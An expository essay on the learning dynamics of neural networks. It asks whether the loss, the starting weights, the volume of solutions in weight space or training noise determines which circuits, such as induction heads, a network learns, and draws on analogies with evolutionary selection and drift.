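# Loss, Initialisation and Chance: What Determines Which Circuits a Neural Network Learns

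## How training builds a circuit, and what "selected" and "neutral" mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers design a training procedure that starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network often contains circuits, which are groups of weights that together carry out a computation a person can describe. Researchers do not choose which circuits form.

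Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can reach the same score and still work differently inside. A network may have the circuits it has for several reasons. Training may have favoured them because they improved the score. They may be common among the weight settings that fit the data. The starting weights and the order of learning may have determined them early in training. Or they may have arisen through changes that did not affect the score. Much of this discussion borrows terms from evolutionary biology, especially "selection", "neutral" and "drift", and these terms need exact definitions before experiments can test claims that use them.

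### Weights, loss and gradient

The loss L is a number that measures how badly the network does on its examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. We can picture L(w), the loss as a function of the weights w, as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight. The gradient ∇L lists the slope in each direction, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. A short enough step against the gradient lowers the loss.

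Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would cost too much. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples instead, which gives an estimate that is right on average and wrong in any single case. The update rule is

w ← w − η(∇L + noise)

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step, and the noise is the difference between the batch's gradient and the full one. The noise can be large. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, froze a small digit-recognising network and compared the updates that different batches would have produced. With 1,024 images per batch the updates pointed almost the same way. With four images, the most common angle between them was about 80 degrees, which is not far from unrelated. Large models mostly train with relatives of SGD such as Adam, which rescales the step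 for each weight, but the skeleton is the same.

### An example of a circuit: the induction head

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a part of the network's graph of computations, where the nodes are components such as attention heads and the edges are the flow of information between them. Put simply, a circuit is a set of weights, neurons or attention heads that together carry out an identifiable computation. "Functional structure" is the wider term for any internal organisation that helps produce the model's outputs.

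The induction head is a circuit in transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers at each token's position, and every component adds its output to these numbers. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value at each position, compares the query at one position with the keys at others, and copies the values from positions whose keys match well.

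Suppose a text contains "Marta Kowalska" once, and some sentences later "Marta" again. Treat each name as one token.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity across. The position of "Kowalska" now carries an extra mark: the token before this one was "Marta".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the second "Marta" that matches exactly this mark, so it attends to "Kowalska".
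3. The value at that position encodes "Kowalska". The head copies it to the second "Marta", and the probability of "Kowalska" as the next token goes up.

This mechanism works on names that never occurred in the training data. Barez and colleagues list it as a case of two heads that together produce in-context learning, the use of information from the prompt. They also caution that researchers can find a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, so a model with an induction head may also copy in other ways.

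The later head is useless in this role without its partner, since it has no mark to match. SGD follows only the current slope of the loss, so an account of how it built the pair must explain how each head affected the loss before the other had formed. The pair's placement within its two layers is arbitrary. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer leaves that output unchanged. With 12 heads per layer, a given pair of layers can hold this circuit in 144 ways, all with the same loss.

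### Where chance enters a run

A run is one complete training of a network. Chance comes into it in several places:

- Starting weights. These have to be random. If two neurons in a layer began with identical weights they would receive identical gradients and stay copies of each other for good. The small initial differences are what allow neurons to take up different roles.
- Data order. The software shuffles the examples, so each run meets them in different batches and a different sequence.
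- Augmentation and dropout. Image training often crops or flips pictures at random. Dropout switches off a random subset of neurons at each step.
- Hardware arithmetic. Computers round their numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In ordinary single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes out as 0 if the machine works from left to right, and as 1 if it does the subtraction first. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from one execution to the next.

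The seed is the number the software uses to compute its "random" choices. The same seed in the same program gives the same starting weights, data shuffles and dropout. One seed often controls all three, but an experimenter can give each its own seed and vary one while keeping the others fixed. The seed does not control the order in which the hardware performs operations, so two runs with the same seed can still differ unless the software fixes that order.

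### Selection and drift in biology

The usual statement of natural selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, whose recipe Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, takes as his starting point. Individuals in a population differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Where all of that holds, the better variants spread. If a variant has frequency p and a fitness advantage s, one generation changes its frequency by

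Δp = sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp).

A variant at 50 per cent with a 2 per cent advantage moves to about 50.5 per cent.

When s = 0, the variant is neutral and the expected change in its frequency is zero. The frequency still changes, because luck partly determines which individuals in a finite population leave offspring. This random change is called drift. Drift can also work against useful variants. In an example from Kucharavy and colleagues, a forest fire kills the deer that had acquired a mutation for digesting grass better. Drift can spread a neutral variant through the whole population, and biologists then call the variant fixed. In a population of N single-copy genomes, a new neutral mutation has a 1/N chance of becoming fixed. Roughly, selection overrides drift when N times s is well above 1.

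Some philosophers of biology, including Robert Brandon, have argued that drift satisfies Lewontin's conditions, since the lucky variant did leave more offspring. Arthur answers that the conditions concern the probability of reproducing, which is the same for neutral variants however many offspring they actually leave, so drift is not selection. A trait's success is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it was selected, and the same caution applies to networks.

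### Carrying the words over to a network

A structure is selected by the loss if it grows or persists because it, or part of it, lowers the training loss. A change in the weights is neutral if it leaves the training loss the same, and drift is neutral change that accumulates through the noise of training. A single network has no population in which a trait could spread, so "fixed" here describes a structure that, once present, lasts to the end of training.

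Neutrality has a simple mathematical test. For a small step of size ε in a direction v,

L(w + εv) ≈ L(w) + ε(v·∇L) + ½ε²(vᵀHv)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the landscape curves. If v·∇L = 0, the direction is neutral to first order: the slope along it is zero.

Suppose a network with two weights multiplies its input by w₁w₂, and the right multiplier is 1, so that L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At w = (2, 1) the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 2). The direction (2, −1) is neutral to first order, because its dot product with the gradient is 2 − 2 = 0. Moving by 0.1 times this vector leads to (2.2, 0.9) and a loss of 0.48. A step of the same length against the gradient leads to (1.9, 0.8) and a loss of 0.135. The small change in the neutral direction comes from curvature. Doubling one weight and halving the other, by contrast, leaves w₁w₂ and therefore the loss exactly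 the same.

The first-order test is uninformative at a minimum, because the gradient there is zero and every direction counts as neutral, even those in which the loss rises steeply a little further out. Kucharavy and colleagues changed their digit network along random directions, by amounts comparable to the spread of its weights. About half of the changes lowered the loss at the random initialisation, but all of them raised it at the optimum. Anyone claiming that a structure is neutral therefore needs to specify the size of the change and the point in training.

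### One lineage, and steered variation

There are two objections to calling any of this selection. SGD changes a single network and has no population to select from, and its changes are not blind, because the gradient steers them.

Arthur deals with the missing population by treating natural selection as one case of cumulative selection, a wider process that requires only that a system's features vary, that some states last longer than others, and that each state builds on recent ones. He illustrates this with a combination lock that has 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Spinning every wheel once a second until the target phrase appears by chance would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, a single lock reaches the phrase in about ten minutes, without a population of locks. Arthur argues that SGD qualifies as cumulative selection because weights far from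 the optimum have large gradients and change quickly, while weights near it change slowly and so persist.

The lock example shows that selection can work without a population, but it applies less closely to SGD. A small gradient makes a state persist, but gradients are also small on plateaus where the loss is high. A weight that has no influence on the output has a gradient of exactly zero, so it persists too. Persistence is therefore not enough to count as selection by the loss, which also requires that the structure be there because it lowers the loss.

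Arthur concedes the point about steering, but replies that admitting biased variation does little harm, since selective breeding is biased too. But a breeder picks among variants that arose without regard to their use, whereas SGD produces no variants to discard. The gradient both determines the change and is the reason for it. So "selection" is a metaphor for the gradient's effect, unless one can show that a process of blind mutation and rejection is equivalent.

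### What the equivalence results assume

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) give the clearest such proof in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. At each step, they add an independent Gaussian random number, with standard deviation σ, to every weight in a single network. If the loss does not rise, they keep the new weights. If it rises by ΔL, they keep them with probability e^(−βΔL), where a larger β makes the rule stricter.

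Before any rejection the proposed changes average to zero. For small mutations the rule rejects an uphill change with a probability of about βΔL, so it removes uphill moves in proportion to how steeply they climb. What remains has an average step of

−(βσ²/2)∇L

which is gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2, plus noise of equal strength in every direction. If β is infinite, so that no uphill move survives, the average step still points down the gradient but has the fixed length σ/√(2π), whatever the steepness.

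The match is exact only as σ goes to zero. In simulations with small but finite mutations, Whitelam and colleagues trained a 90-weight network on a sine curve, and the average of 1,000 mutation runs closely followed gradient descent. The average of 100 runs also did so for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. In a test with β = 1,000, individual paths bore little resemblance to the gradient path, although their average approximated it. With large enough mutations, the average stops matching too.

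The result holds for any acceptance rule that makes a fitter mutant more likely to win, provided that mutations are equally likely in all directions. The parts of the step perpendicular to the gradient then cancel, leaving only the part along it. The result also requires a fitness function that never changes, a genome that is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers, vanishingly small mutations, a contest between one parent and one mutant at a time, and no exchange of genes. It extends to larger populations if mutations are so rare that each one spreads or dies out before the next arises, or if mutations are frequent but genes mix completely and the mutations do not affect each other's fitness. Real evolution meets none of these conditions fully.

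Kucharavy and colleagues start from a population genetics model with strong selection and rare mutation. They prove that, on a smooth landscape with a non-zero gradient, picking the best of N random changes converges to an SGD step as N goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero. They liken a finite N to added noise, and so to drift. The assumption of infinite N is important, because they calculate that random sampling has almost no chance of landing within 30 degrees of the gradient once there are more than about 100 weights. A population of 20 still trained their network of 9,854 parameters to over 60 per cent accuracy in 800 steps, which they attribute to the many different directions that lower the loss. This result is stronger evidence that mutation can train a network than that it does so in the way SGD does.

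### Where the equivalence gives out

In these set-ups, the average step almost inevitably follows the gradient, because mutations have no preferred direction and only the slope of the loss distinguishes one direction from another. The objections concern every other property of the step.

The most important difference is the noise. In the mutation models, it is the same in every direction and doesn't depend on the data, whereas in SGD it comes from the choice of examples. Suppose two weights have gradients that are zero on average, but any example that pushes one up also pushes the other up. The weights drift under both processes, but SGD always moves them together, while mutation is just as likely to raise one and lower the other.

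The gap is wider still in the two-weight network above. Each example's gradient is some multiple g of (w₂, w₁), which is always at right angles to the neutral direction (w₁, −w₂). However noisy the batches, SGD therefore gets no first-order push along the neutral direction, while blind mutation wanders freely along it. But because SGD's steps have finite length, each one multiplies the difference w₁² − w₂² by (1 − η²g²). For small steps, this slowly but steadily evens out the two weights' magnitudes, even though the loss does not depend on how they share the work. SGD's movement here is therefore unlike drift in biology, which is pictured as an aimless walk.

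Plain SGD also differs from mutation with a strict acceptance rule in that its steps are proportional to the gradient. With finite steps, guessing and checking responds to both the slope and the curvature of the landscape, whereas a single SGD step depends only on the slope.

One can reply that Adam also rescales its steps and nobody insists on a constant learning rate there, and that a mutation model with a varying environment could produce correlated changes. Both replies seem fair, but whether they are enough depends on what the equivalence is used for. It holds up well as support for the claim that both processes move towards lower loss by small local improvements. It is much less help in explaining which circuit a particular run learns. Suppose two runs place the induction head in different heads of the same layer. The average of their weights need not contain a working copy of either,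 so a theorem about averages over runs tells us little about which head a given run will use. The noise may well decide that, and the two processes differ in their noise. We can therefore describe the gradient's push as selection by the loss, but results about drift, such as the 1/N chance of fixation, do not carry over.

### Three questions to keep apart

The question of origin is why a structure arose at all. For the induction head, this means asking whether the previous-token head was already lowering the loss in some other way when the later head began to use it. Finding out requires evidence from during training. Selection is one possible answer, but biologists also have a theory, constructive neutral evolution, in which neutral changes build complex machinery.

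A structure may persist to the end of training because removing it would raise the loss. It may also persist because training no longer acts on it, as with a vestigial structure, which was useful earlier in training but no longer is. Removing the structure from the finished model helps to tell these cases apart.

The question of choice is why the network has this structure rather than another equally good one. The final loss can't explain this, because it is the same for all the alternatives. The loss earlier in training might, if one candidate had a lower loss then. Otherwise, the explanation must be how common each solution is, drift, or path dependence, which is the sensitivity of the final model to the details and order of its training. Investigating this requires many training runs.

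A circuit's formation, persistence and placement can have different causes. The loss may explain why an induction head formed and persisted, while the starting weights determined which of the 144 placements it took. If deleting the head from a finished model raises the loss, that is good evidence about why it persisted, but it doesn't settle why the head formed or took that placement.

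## The view that the loss selects

The simplest argument for this view is that a working circuit is very unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose a circuit needs ten weights, and each must lie in the right tenth of its range. If the weights take their values independently and at random, the probability that all ten are right is (1/10)¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. With twenty weights, it is one in 10²⁰. Researchers nevertheless find circuits in trained networks, so something other than luck must set the weights, and the obvious candidate is the loss.

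The arithmetic rests on assumptions that favour the conclusion. Several arrangements may do the same job. If there were 144 equally good placements, as for the induction head, the odds would rise to about one in 70 million. A model with 100 billion weights also contains 10 billion separate groups of ten, so on average one group would have the right values before training began. That group would still need the right connections to the inputs and outputs, and the random activity around it would probably obscure its effect. The argument is therefore weak for very small circuits in very large networks, but it strengthens quickly as circuits grow, because each additional weight cuts the odds tenfold.

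Selection avoids these odds because it can find the ten weights separately. Ten separate searches take far fewer tries than one search for the whole combination, as with the combination lock that holds each correct letter. This works only if a partly correct circuit already lowers the loss.

### What improbability proves

Most biologists dismiss drift as an explanation of something like the vertebrate eye because its probability is tiny, though not zero. The philosopher Elliott Sober objects to the form of this reasoning. A low probability doesn't refute a hypothesis, since the same outcome may be improbable on every hypothesis available. The exact weights of a trained network, to eight decimal places, are fantastically improbable whether the loss selected them or not. What matters is the ratio

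P(outcome | selection) / P(outcome | drift).

If gradient training produced the ten-weight circuit in only one run out of five, the ratio would still be 2 billion to one in favour of selection. The ratio for an induction head's placement may be one to one. If every placement has a probability of 1/144 under both hypotheses, finding the circuit in a particular pair of heads does not favour either one. Sober's analysis therefore supports the improbability argument for a circuit's existence but not for its arbitrary details.

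The comparison also depends on where the process started and where the optimum lies, since a trait that has moved away from its optimum is better evidence for drift than one that has moved towards it. Biologists have to infer both the starting point and the optimum, whereas a network's starting weights are recorded and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the run.

### Building and maintaining

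A further argument is that an explanation of complexity has to include how it arose. Brunet, Doolittle and Bielawski (2021), in *The role of purifying selection*, distinguish positive selection, which spreads a new variant because it is better, from purifying selection, which removes variants that damage something already there. They object to definitions of biological function that require only purifying selection. William Paley, who took the complexity of living things as evidence of a creator, could have agreed that blinding an animal harms it. Purifying selection explains why animals keep their eyes, but in the Darwinian explanation, eyes arose because positive selection added one improvement to another.

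Telling the two apart requires knowing the history. If 99 per cent of a population carries one variant and 1 per cent another, the better variant may be about to take over, or a harmful mutation may have just appeared. Deleting a circuit from a trained network likewise tests only whether the loss maintains it. But researchers can save copies of the weights throughout training, which gives them a record that biologists rarely have.

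Brunet and colleagues think that the spliceosome, the large molecular machine that cuts unneeded stretches out of RNA, arose mostly through neutral changes rather than positive selection. Another of their examples, EDN, is harder for the selection view to explain. EDN is a protein that digests viral RNA in Old World monkeys and hominids, and its high activity depends on two particular amino acids. When the two changes were tested in the laboratory in both orders, the first change lowered the activity each time, by 46 per cent in one order and 21 per cent in the other. The accepted explanation is that drift fixed the first change and selection then fixed the second. If a circuit in a network also needs two parts, and neither is useful alone, the gradient has to build them in some other way.

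### Two parts that are useless alone

The two-weight network that served to illustrate neutral directions is also the smallest circuit of this kind. Call the strengths of its two parts a and b, so that the output is ab, the target is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − ab)². If either part is missing the output is zero, so neither does anything by itself. With very small steps, and with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, gradient descent gives

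da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab).

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these equations as part of their work on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear operations between them. The push on each part is proportional to the strength of the other. When both parts have the same strength u, the two equations become one:

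du/dt = u(1 − u²).

When u starts at 0.01, the output starts at 0.0001 and reaches one half at time 4.6, which is about 460 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Little seems to happen for most of this time. At time 3.5 the output is only 0.1, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.405. At time 5.7 the output is 0.9 and the loss is 0.005. The parts grow at a nearly constant percentage rate from the first step, but at first their product is too small to reduce the loss noticeably.

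The starting values matter in a few special cases:

- If a and b are both exactly zero, neither receives a gradient and the circuit never starts, although the loss is high. This balance is unstable, so a small disturbance is normally enough to end it.
- If a = 0.01 and b = 0, then a receives no gradient at first but b does. The circuit reaches half strength at about time 5.3, only slightly later than when both parts begin at 0.01.
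- If a = 0.01 and b = −0.01, both shrink towards zero and the circuit fails to form. This needs an exact match. From a = 0.02 and b = −0.01, b rises through zero and the pair then grows normally.

So training on the loss can produce two parts that are each useless without the other, provided the starting weights contain a trace of at least one of them, as small random weights almost always do. In EDN, evolution could not proceed until a mutation occurred, whereas every weight in a network is there from the start and can change by a small amount.

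The same reasoning suggests how an induction head might begin. An attention head whose queries and keys are still near zero attends almost equally to all the tokens available to it, including the previous one. It can therefore pass on a diluted copy of the previous token's identity, which gives the later head something to match. Experiments during training are needed to establish whether real induction heads start this way.

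Once the pair is complete, the gradient also maintains it. If something pushes a from 1 to 1.1, the output is too high and both parts shrink until they settle at a ≈ 1.054 and b ≈ 0.949. The output is again 1, but neither part has returned to its old value. Brunet and colleagues describe a similar process in biology, where selection can repair damage from drift with a compensating change elsewhere.

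### Long chains are slow

With three parts in a row the output is abc, and the push on each part is the product of the other two. If all three have strength u, then

du/dt = u²(1 − u³).

From u = 0.01, reaching half strength now takes a time of about 99 instead of 4.6. This is partly because the output starts lower, at 0.000001 rather than 0.0001. But even if the three parts each start at 0.0464, which gives a starting output of 0.0001, the time is about 21.

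| Parts in the chain | Time to half strength, each part starting at 0.01 | Each part starting at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 99 | 199 |
| 4 | about 5,000 | about 20,000 |

Halving the starting strength hardly changes the time a two-part circuit takes to learn, but it doubles the time for three parts and quadruples it for four. The gradient can grow one part of a three-part circuit from exactly zero, but if two parts are zero, none of the three receives a gradient. The circuit then can't begin to form unless noise or some other use for those weights moves them away from zero.

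Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that training can also be slow when the starting weights aren't tiny. He studied chains of k single weights, with starting values drawn from a distribution with mean zero and variance one, as a standard initialisation method prescribes for layers of width one. A typical weight is then slightly smaller than 1 in size, about 0.8 on average for a Gaussian distribution, so the product of many such weights is tiny. For a broad class of losses, the number of steps needed to converge grows exponentially with k. Starting every weight close to 1 doesn't help if the target is negative, because the weights first shrink together and then spend a long time near zero before one of them changes sign. Shamir also found slow convergence in experiments with layers of 25 by 25 weights.

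This result is about plain gradient descent, and Shamir says that adaptive step sizes, added noise or a different initialisation might avoid it. An optimiser that moved every weight by a fixed amount, however small its gradient, would build three equal parts almost as fast as two. Adam partly does this. Saxe and colleagues also trained linear networks with up to 100 layers to recognise digits, and found that learning time stopped growing with depth when the initial weight matrices were random and orthogonal, which preserves the length of every signal. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total, so signals have short routes past most layers. A circuit in which many weak parts must multiply together is hard for gradient descent to start, so we should expect the loss to favour circuits with a short useful version that training can extend.

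### A test against random search

The product example is relatively easy to learn because strengthening either part helps as soon as the other exists. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) used a harder test called sparse parity, in which a partly correct answer is no help. The input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k particular bits, which the network has to identify. With 50 bits of which three matter, there are 19,600 possible sets. Predicting with the product of a wrong set is no more accurate than a coin toss, even if two of the three bits are right.

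They trained small networks of 15 main designs on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, with two, three or four relevant bits. For every combination of settings, there was at least one learning rate at which the networks solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. The error typically stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped quickly, which looks like a random search that eventually finds the answer.

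Three of their observations count against a blind search. Every try in a blind search has the same chance of success, so the first try is the most likely time to finish, yet in a million trials no run finished far ahead of the typical time. Lucky starting weights can't explain the successes either, because the chance that a random network starts close to the answer falls exponentially with n and is much smaller than the chance of guessing the right set. When they repeated training from the same starting weights with different random batches, the finishing times stayed close together, but they varied considerably with different starting weights, so the successes did not come from the noise of SGD.

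A small example shows where the gradient's information comes from. Suppose a network multiplies three weighted sums, each over its own group of bits, and only one bit in each group matters. Call the weights on the relevant bits a, b and c, and suppose that the loss falls as the output agrees better with the correct answer. Averaged over all inputs, every product that includes an irrelevant bit cancels out, so the average push on a is bc and the push on the irrelevant weights is zero. If all the weights begin at 0.1, the push on a is 0.01. The starting weights contain a little of every possible set of bits, and the gradient strengthens the right one, so the network doesn't have to guess a set. The relevant weights grow in the same way as in the three-part chain, including its long plateau. Barak and colleagues proved that, for a similar idealised network, the error stays at or above 49 per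 cent for nearly all of the time that continuous training takes to succeed.

This is strong evidence that the loss can build a structure while the loss curve looks flat. It is less clear how far the result extends to large models, because the task is artificial and training time for longer strings grew faster than the initial pattern predicted. The starting weights also largely determined when each run succeeded.

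### How weight decay removes what the loss does not maintain

The gradient builds and repairs useful parts of a network but does not remove useless ones, because it is zero for any weight that has no effect on the output. A vestigial structure in a network is the counterpart of what Brunet and colleagues call a "relic", a trait that selection once favoured but no longer acts on.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, changes this. At every step it shrinks each weight slightly towards zero:

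w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L

where λ sets the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a weight that the loss no longer affects loses half its size in about 6,900 steps. After 100,000 steps it has less than a ten-thousandth left. A useful weight shrinks too, but the output then falls short of its target and the gradient pushes the weight back up.

The two-part circuit shows where the balance lies. If the target is s instead of 1, equal parts now obey

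du/dt = u(s − λ − u²)

so the output settles at s − λ. With s = 1 and λ = 0.01 the circuit keeps 99 per cent of its strength. If s is smaller than λ, it disappears, even though it was lowering the training loss. Decay therefore removes weakly useful structures as well as useless ones. It can also stop a long chain from forming. Three parts with strength 0.01 each receive a push of 0.0001 from the loss, but with λ = 0.02 the decay pulls each of them down by 0.0002, and they shrink to nothing before they can become useful.

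Weight decay can also select among solutions that have the same loss. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit of extremely weak decay and endless training, in which the network first minimises the loss, then finds the smallest weights that achieve it. Real training stops long before this limit, so a relic may survive because the run ended too early. It may also survive because a working circuit uses some of the same weights.

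### What should repeat across seeds

If the loss determines which structures form, networks trained on the same data should learn the same useful structures in a similar order. Saxe and colleagues derived exact predictions of this for deep linear networks. They divided the task into modes, independent patterns that each link a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs with strength s. In the simplest case, each mode behaves like the ab circuit with target s, so learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s. Starting from an output of 0.0001, a mode with s = 1 reaches half its strength at time 4.6, and one with s = 0.25 does so at time 15.6.

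The loss also determines which modes a network learns when it is too small to learn them all. With three hidden neurons and seven modes, there are 35 possible sets of three modes to learn, and the gradient is zero at each of the corresponding solutions. Only the solution with the three strongest modes is stable, while a small disturbance is enough to move the network away from any of the other 34. Training from different seeds should therefore end with the same three modes.

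Saxe and colleagues checked the predicted time course on 32 input patterns whose features came from a branching tree. The predicted curves matched linear networks with small random starting weights reasonably well. They also matched a network with a nonlinear operation, although Saxe and colleagues warned that this match probably depends on the task. Linear networks are a useful guide because, as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) points out, adding hidden layers changes how they learn but not what they can compute. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) also report in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* that their results for linear networks proved relevant to nonlinear ones. These findings don't guarantee that a circuit such as an induction head behaves like a mode.

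The prediction also holds only if training changes the network's internal features. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a 200-neuron network that learns to imitate one with three neurons. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions used by the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights barely moved. A falling loss is therefore not enough to show that training has built a circuit, because with a large output scale, many tiny adjustments to random features can also lower the loss.

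Even where the loss does lead to the circuit, it doesn't fully determine the weights. In the two-part example, a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 have the same loss. The sum a + b never changes sign during training, so a positive sum at the start leads to positive weights and a negative sum to negative weights. The relative sizes of a and b also depend on the start, because a² − b² stays constant under very small steps. Training from a = 2 and b = 0 ends at about a = 2.06 and b = 0.49, where the loss is the same as at a = b = 1. Weight decay would gradually even out the two sizes, but it doesn't favour the positive or negative solution, because their weights are equally large.

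The same freedom exists in Saxe's larger networks, where the loss fixes the modes but not which combination of hidden neurons carries each one. So the view predicts that networks trained from different seeds will learn the same functions, those the loss requires, but not which of several equally good circuits will perform them. When two such circuits grow at once, each reduces the error that drives the other's growth, so a small lead at the start may determine which one the network learns.

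## The view that common solutions win

One view is that volume determines which of several solutions with the same loss a network learns. A function's volume is the share of weight space taken up by the networks that compute it. If one function that fits the training data has a million times the volume of another, training should nearly always end at the larger one, largely regardless of the path it takes.

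### The arrival of the frequent

This idea comes partly from evolutionary biology. An RNA molecule is a sequence built from four chemical letters that folds into a shape, and many sequences fold into the same shape. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that, for sequences of 20 letters, the most common shape has about 10 orders of magnitude more sequences than the rarest. For 100 letters, the estimated difference is over 50 orders of magnitude.

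Mutations change the sequence without regard to its shape, so they produce common shapes more often. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, calculated that the typical time until a shape first appears is inversely proportional to how often mutations lead to it. They estimated that these times differed by ten orders of magnitude in their simulated RNA populations.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects selection. Suppose a population produces one mutant per generation. One mutation in 1,000 leads to shape A, which has a 1 per cent fitness advantage, and one in a million leads to shape B, which has a 10 per cent advantage. A new mutant with a small advantage s escapes early extinction with a probability of roughly 2s, which is 2 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B. A successful A mutant therefore arises about once in 50,000 generations and a successful B mutant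 about once in 5 million. A takes over first about 99 times out of 100, although B's fitness advantage is ten times larger.

Schaper and Louis found this effect in simulations where two shapes were both fitter than the population's current one. The more common of the two was much more likely to become fixed, even when the rarer one was far fitter. The effect didn't require the population to reach equilibrium, because the rare shape arrived too late or not at all.

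In SGD, the volume of weight space a solution occupies could matter only through the random starting weights and the region that training crosses. Only experiments can establish how much it matters.

### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the rule that assigns a function to every setting of the weights the parameter–function map:

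M: Θ → F, θ ↦ f_θ

Here Θ is the space of weight settings, F is the set of functions the network can compute, and f_θ is the function that the weights θ produce. P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights produce f.

A single neuron shows how this works. It outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ is positive, where each input is +1 or −1 and each weight is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If the magnitude of one weight is larger than the magnitudes of the other two combined, the output depends only on that weight's input, which it either matches or reverses. Otherwise the output is a majority vote, possibly with some inputs reversed. Each of the six single-input functions has a probability of 1/12 and each of the eight majority votes has a probability of 1/16, so even in one neuron each simpler function is slightly more common.

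Now add two training examples, (+1, +1, +1) and (+1, −1, −1), and let "yes" be the right answer to both. Three functions fit: following the first input, a vote with the second input reversed, and a vote with the third reversed. About 21 per cent of random weight settings fit both examples. Among these, 40 per cent follow the first input and 30 per cent compute each of the votes. These percentages are the functions' Bayesian probabilities, given by

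P_B(f|S) = P(f)/P(S)

for any f that fits the training set S, where P(S) is the chance that random weights fit S. The data rule functions out, but they don't change the relative odds of those that remain.

In larger networks the preference for simple functions is far stronger. Valle Pérez and colleagues start from an upper limit that holds for a wide class of maps,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the map. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) connects this kind of limit with the old thought of a monkey at a keyboard. A monkey that types computer programs hits on a short program far more often than a long one, so outputs with short programs turn up more. The limit doesn't prove that a given map is biased, only that complex functions can't be the common ones if it is.

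To measure the bias, Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to 10 billion random weight settings for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. Some functions appeared again and again, and all the frequent ones had low complexity. If the network's roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible functions were all equally likely, the same one would practically never appear twice. The frequencies closely followed a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1.1 per cent and the r-th most common has 1/r of that. Extrapolated to all the functions, the curve gives probabilities spanning 39 orders of magnitude, though 10 billion samples can cover only about ten of them. The network generalised badly when trained on complex targets, as one would expect from a preference for simplicity.

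### How often SGD finds each function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether training finds functions in proportion to their volume. In the main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They used 10,000 training images and stopped each run as soon as the network classified all of them correctly. They identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, so 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions fit the training data.

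They repeated the training a million times from random starting weights and counted how often it produced each function. For the Bayesian probabilities, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly describes the outputs of random networks with infinitely wide layers.

The two counts agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability in both. Their two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although they were many orders of magnitude above the average of 10⁻³⁰. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples covered 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian draws. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process, so gradient training gave no advantage here. Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement for other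 optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for film reviews.

The agreement depended on the strength of the bias. When they gave 20 per cent of the training images random labels, the functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3 per cent of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3 per cent of the optimiser's. The optimiser's test error was 13.4 per cent, against 5.8 per cent for the Bayesian samples. They think volume dominates only when differences in volume are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects training.

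Training settings also affected test error. With the Adam optimiser, it rose from 1.13 per cent with batches of 32 images to 2.67 per cent with batches of 512, and quadrupling the learning rate brought it back down to 2.14 per cent. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order because they want to explain why networks generalise at all. These effects may be the main interest for anyone asking why two seeds differ.

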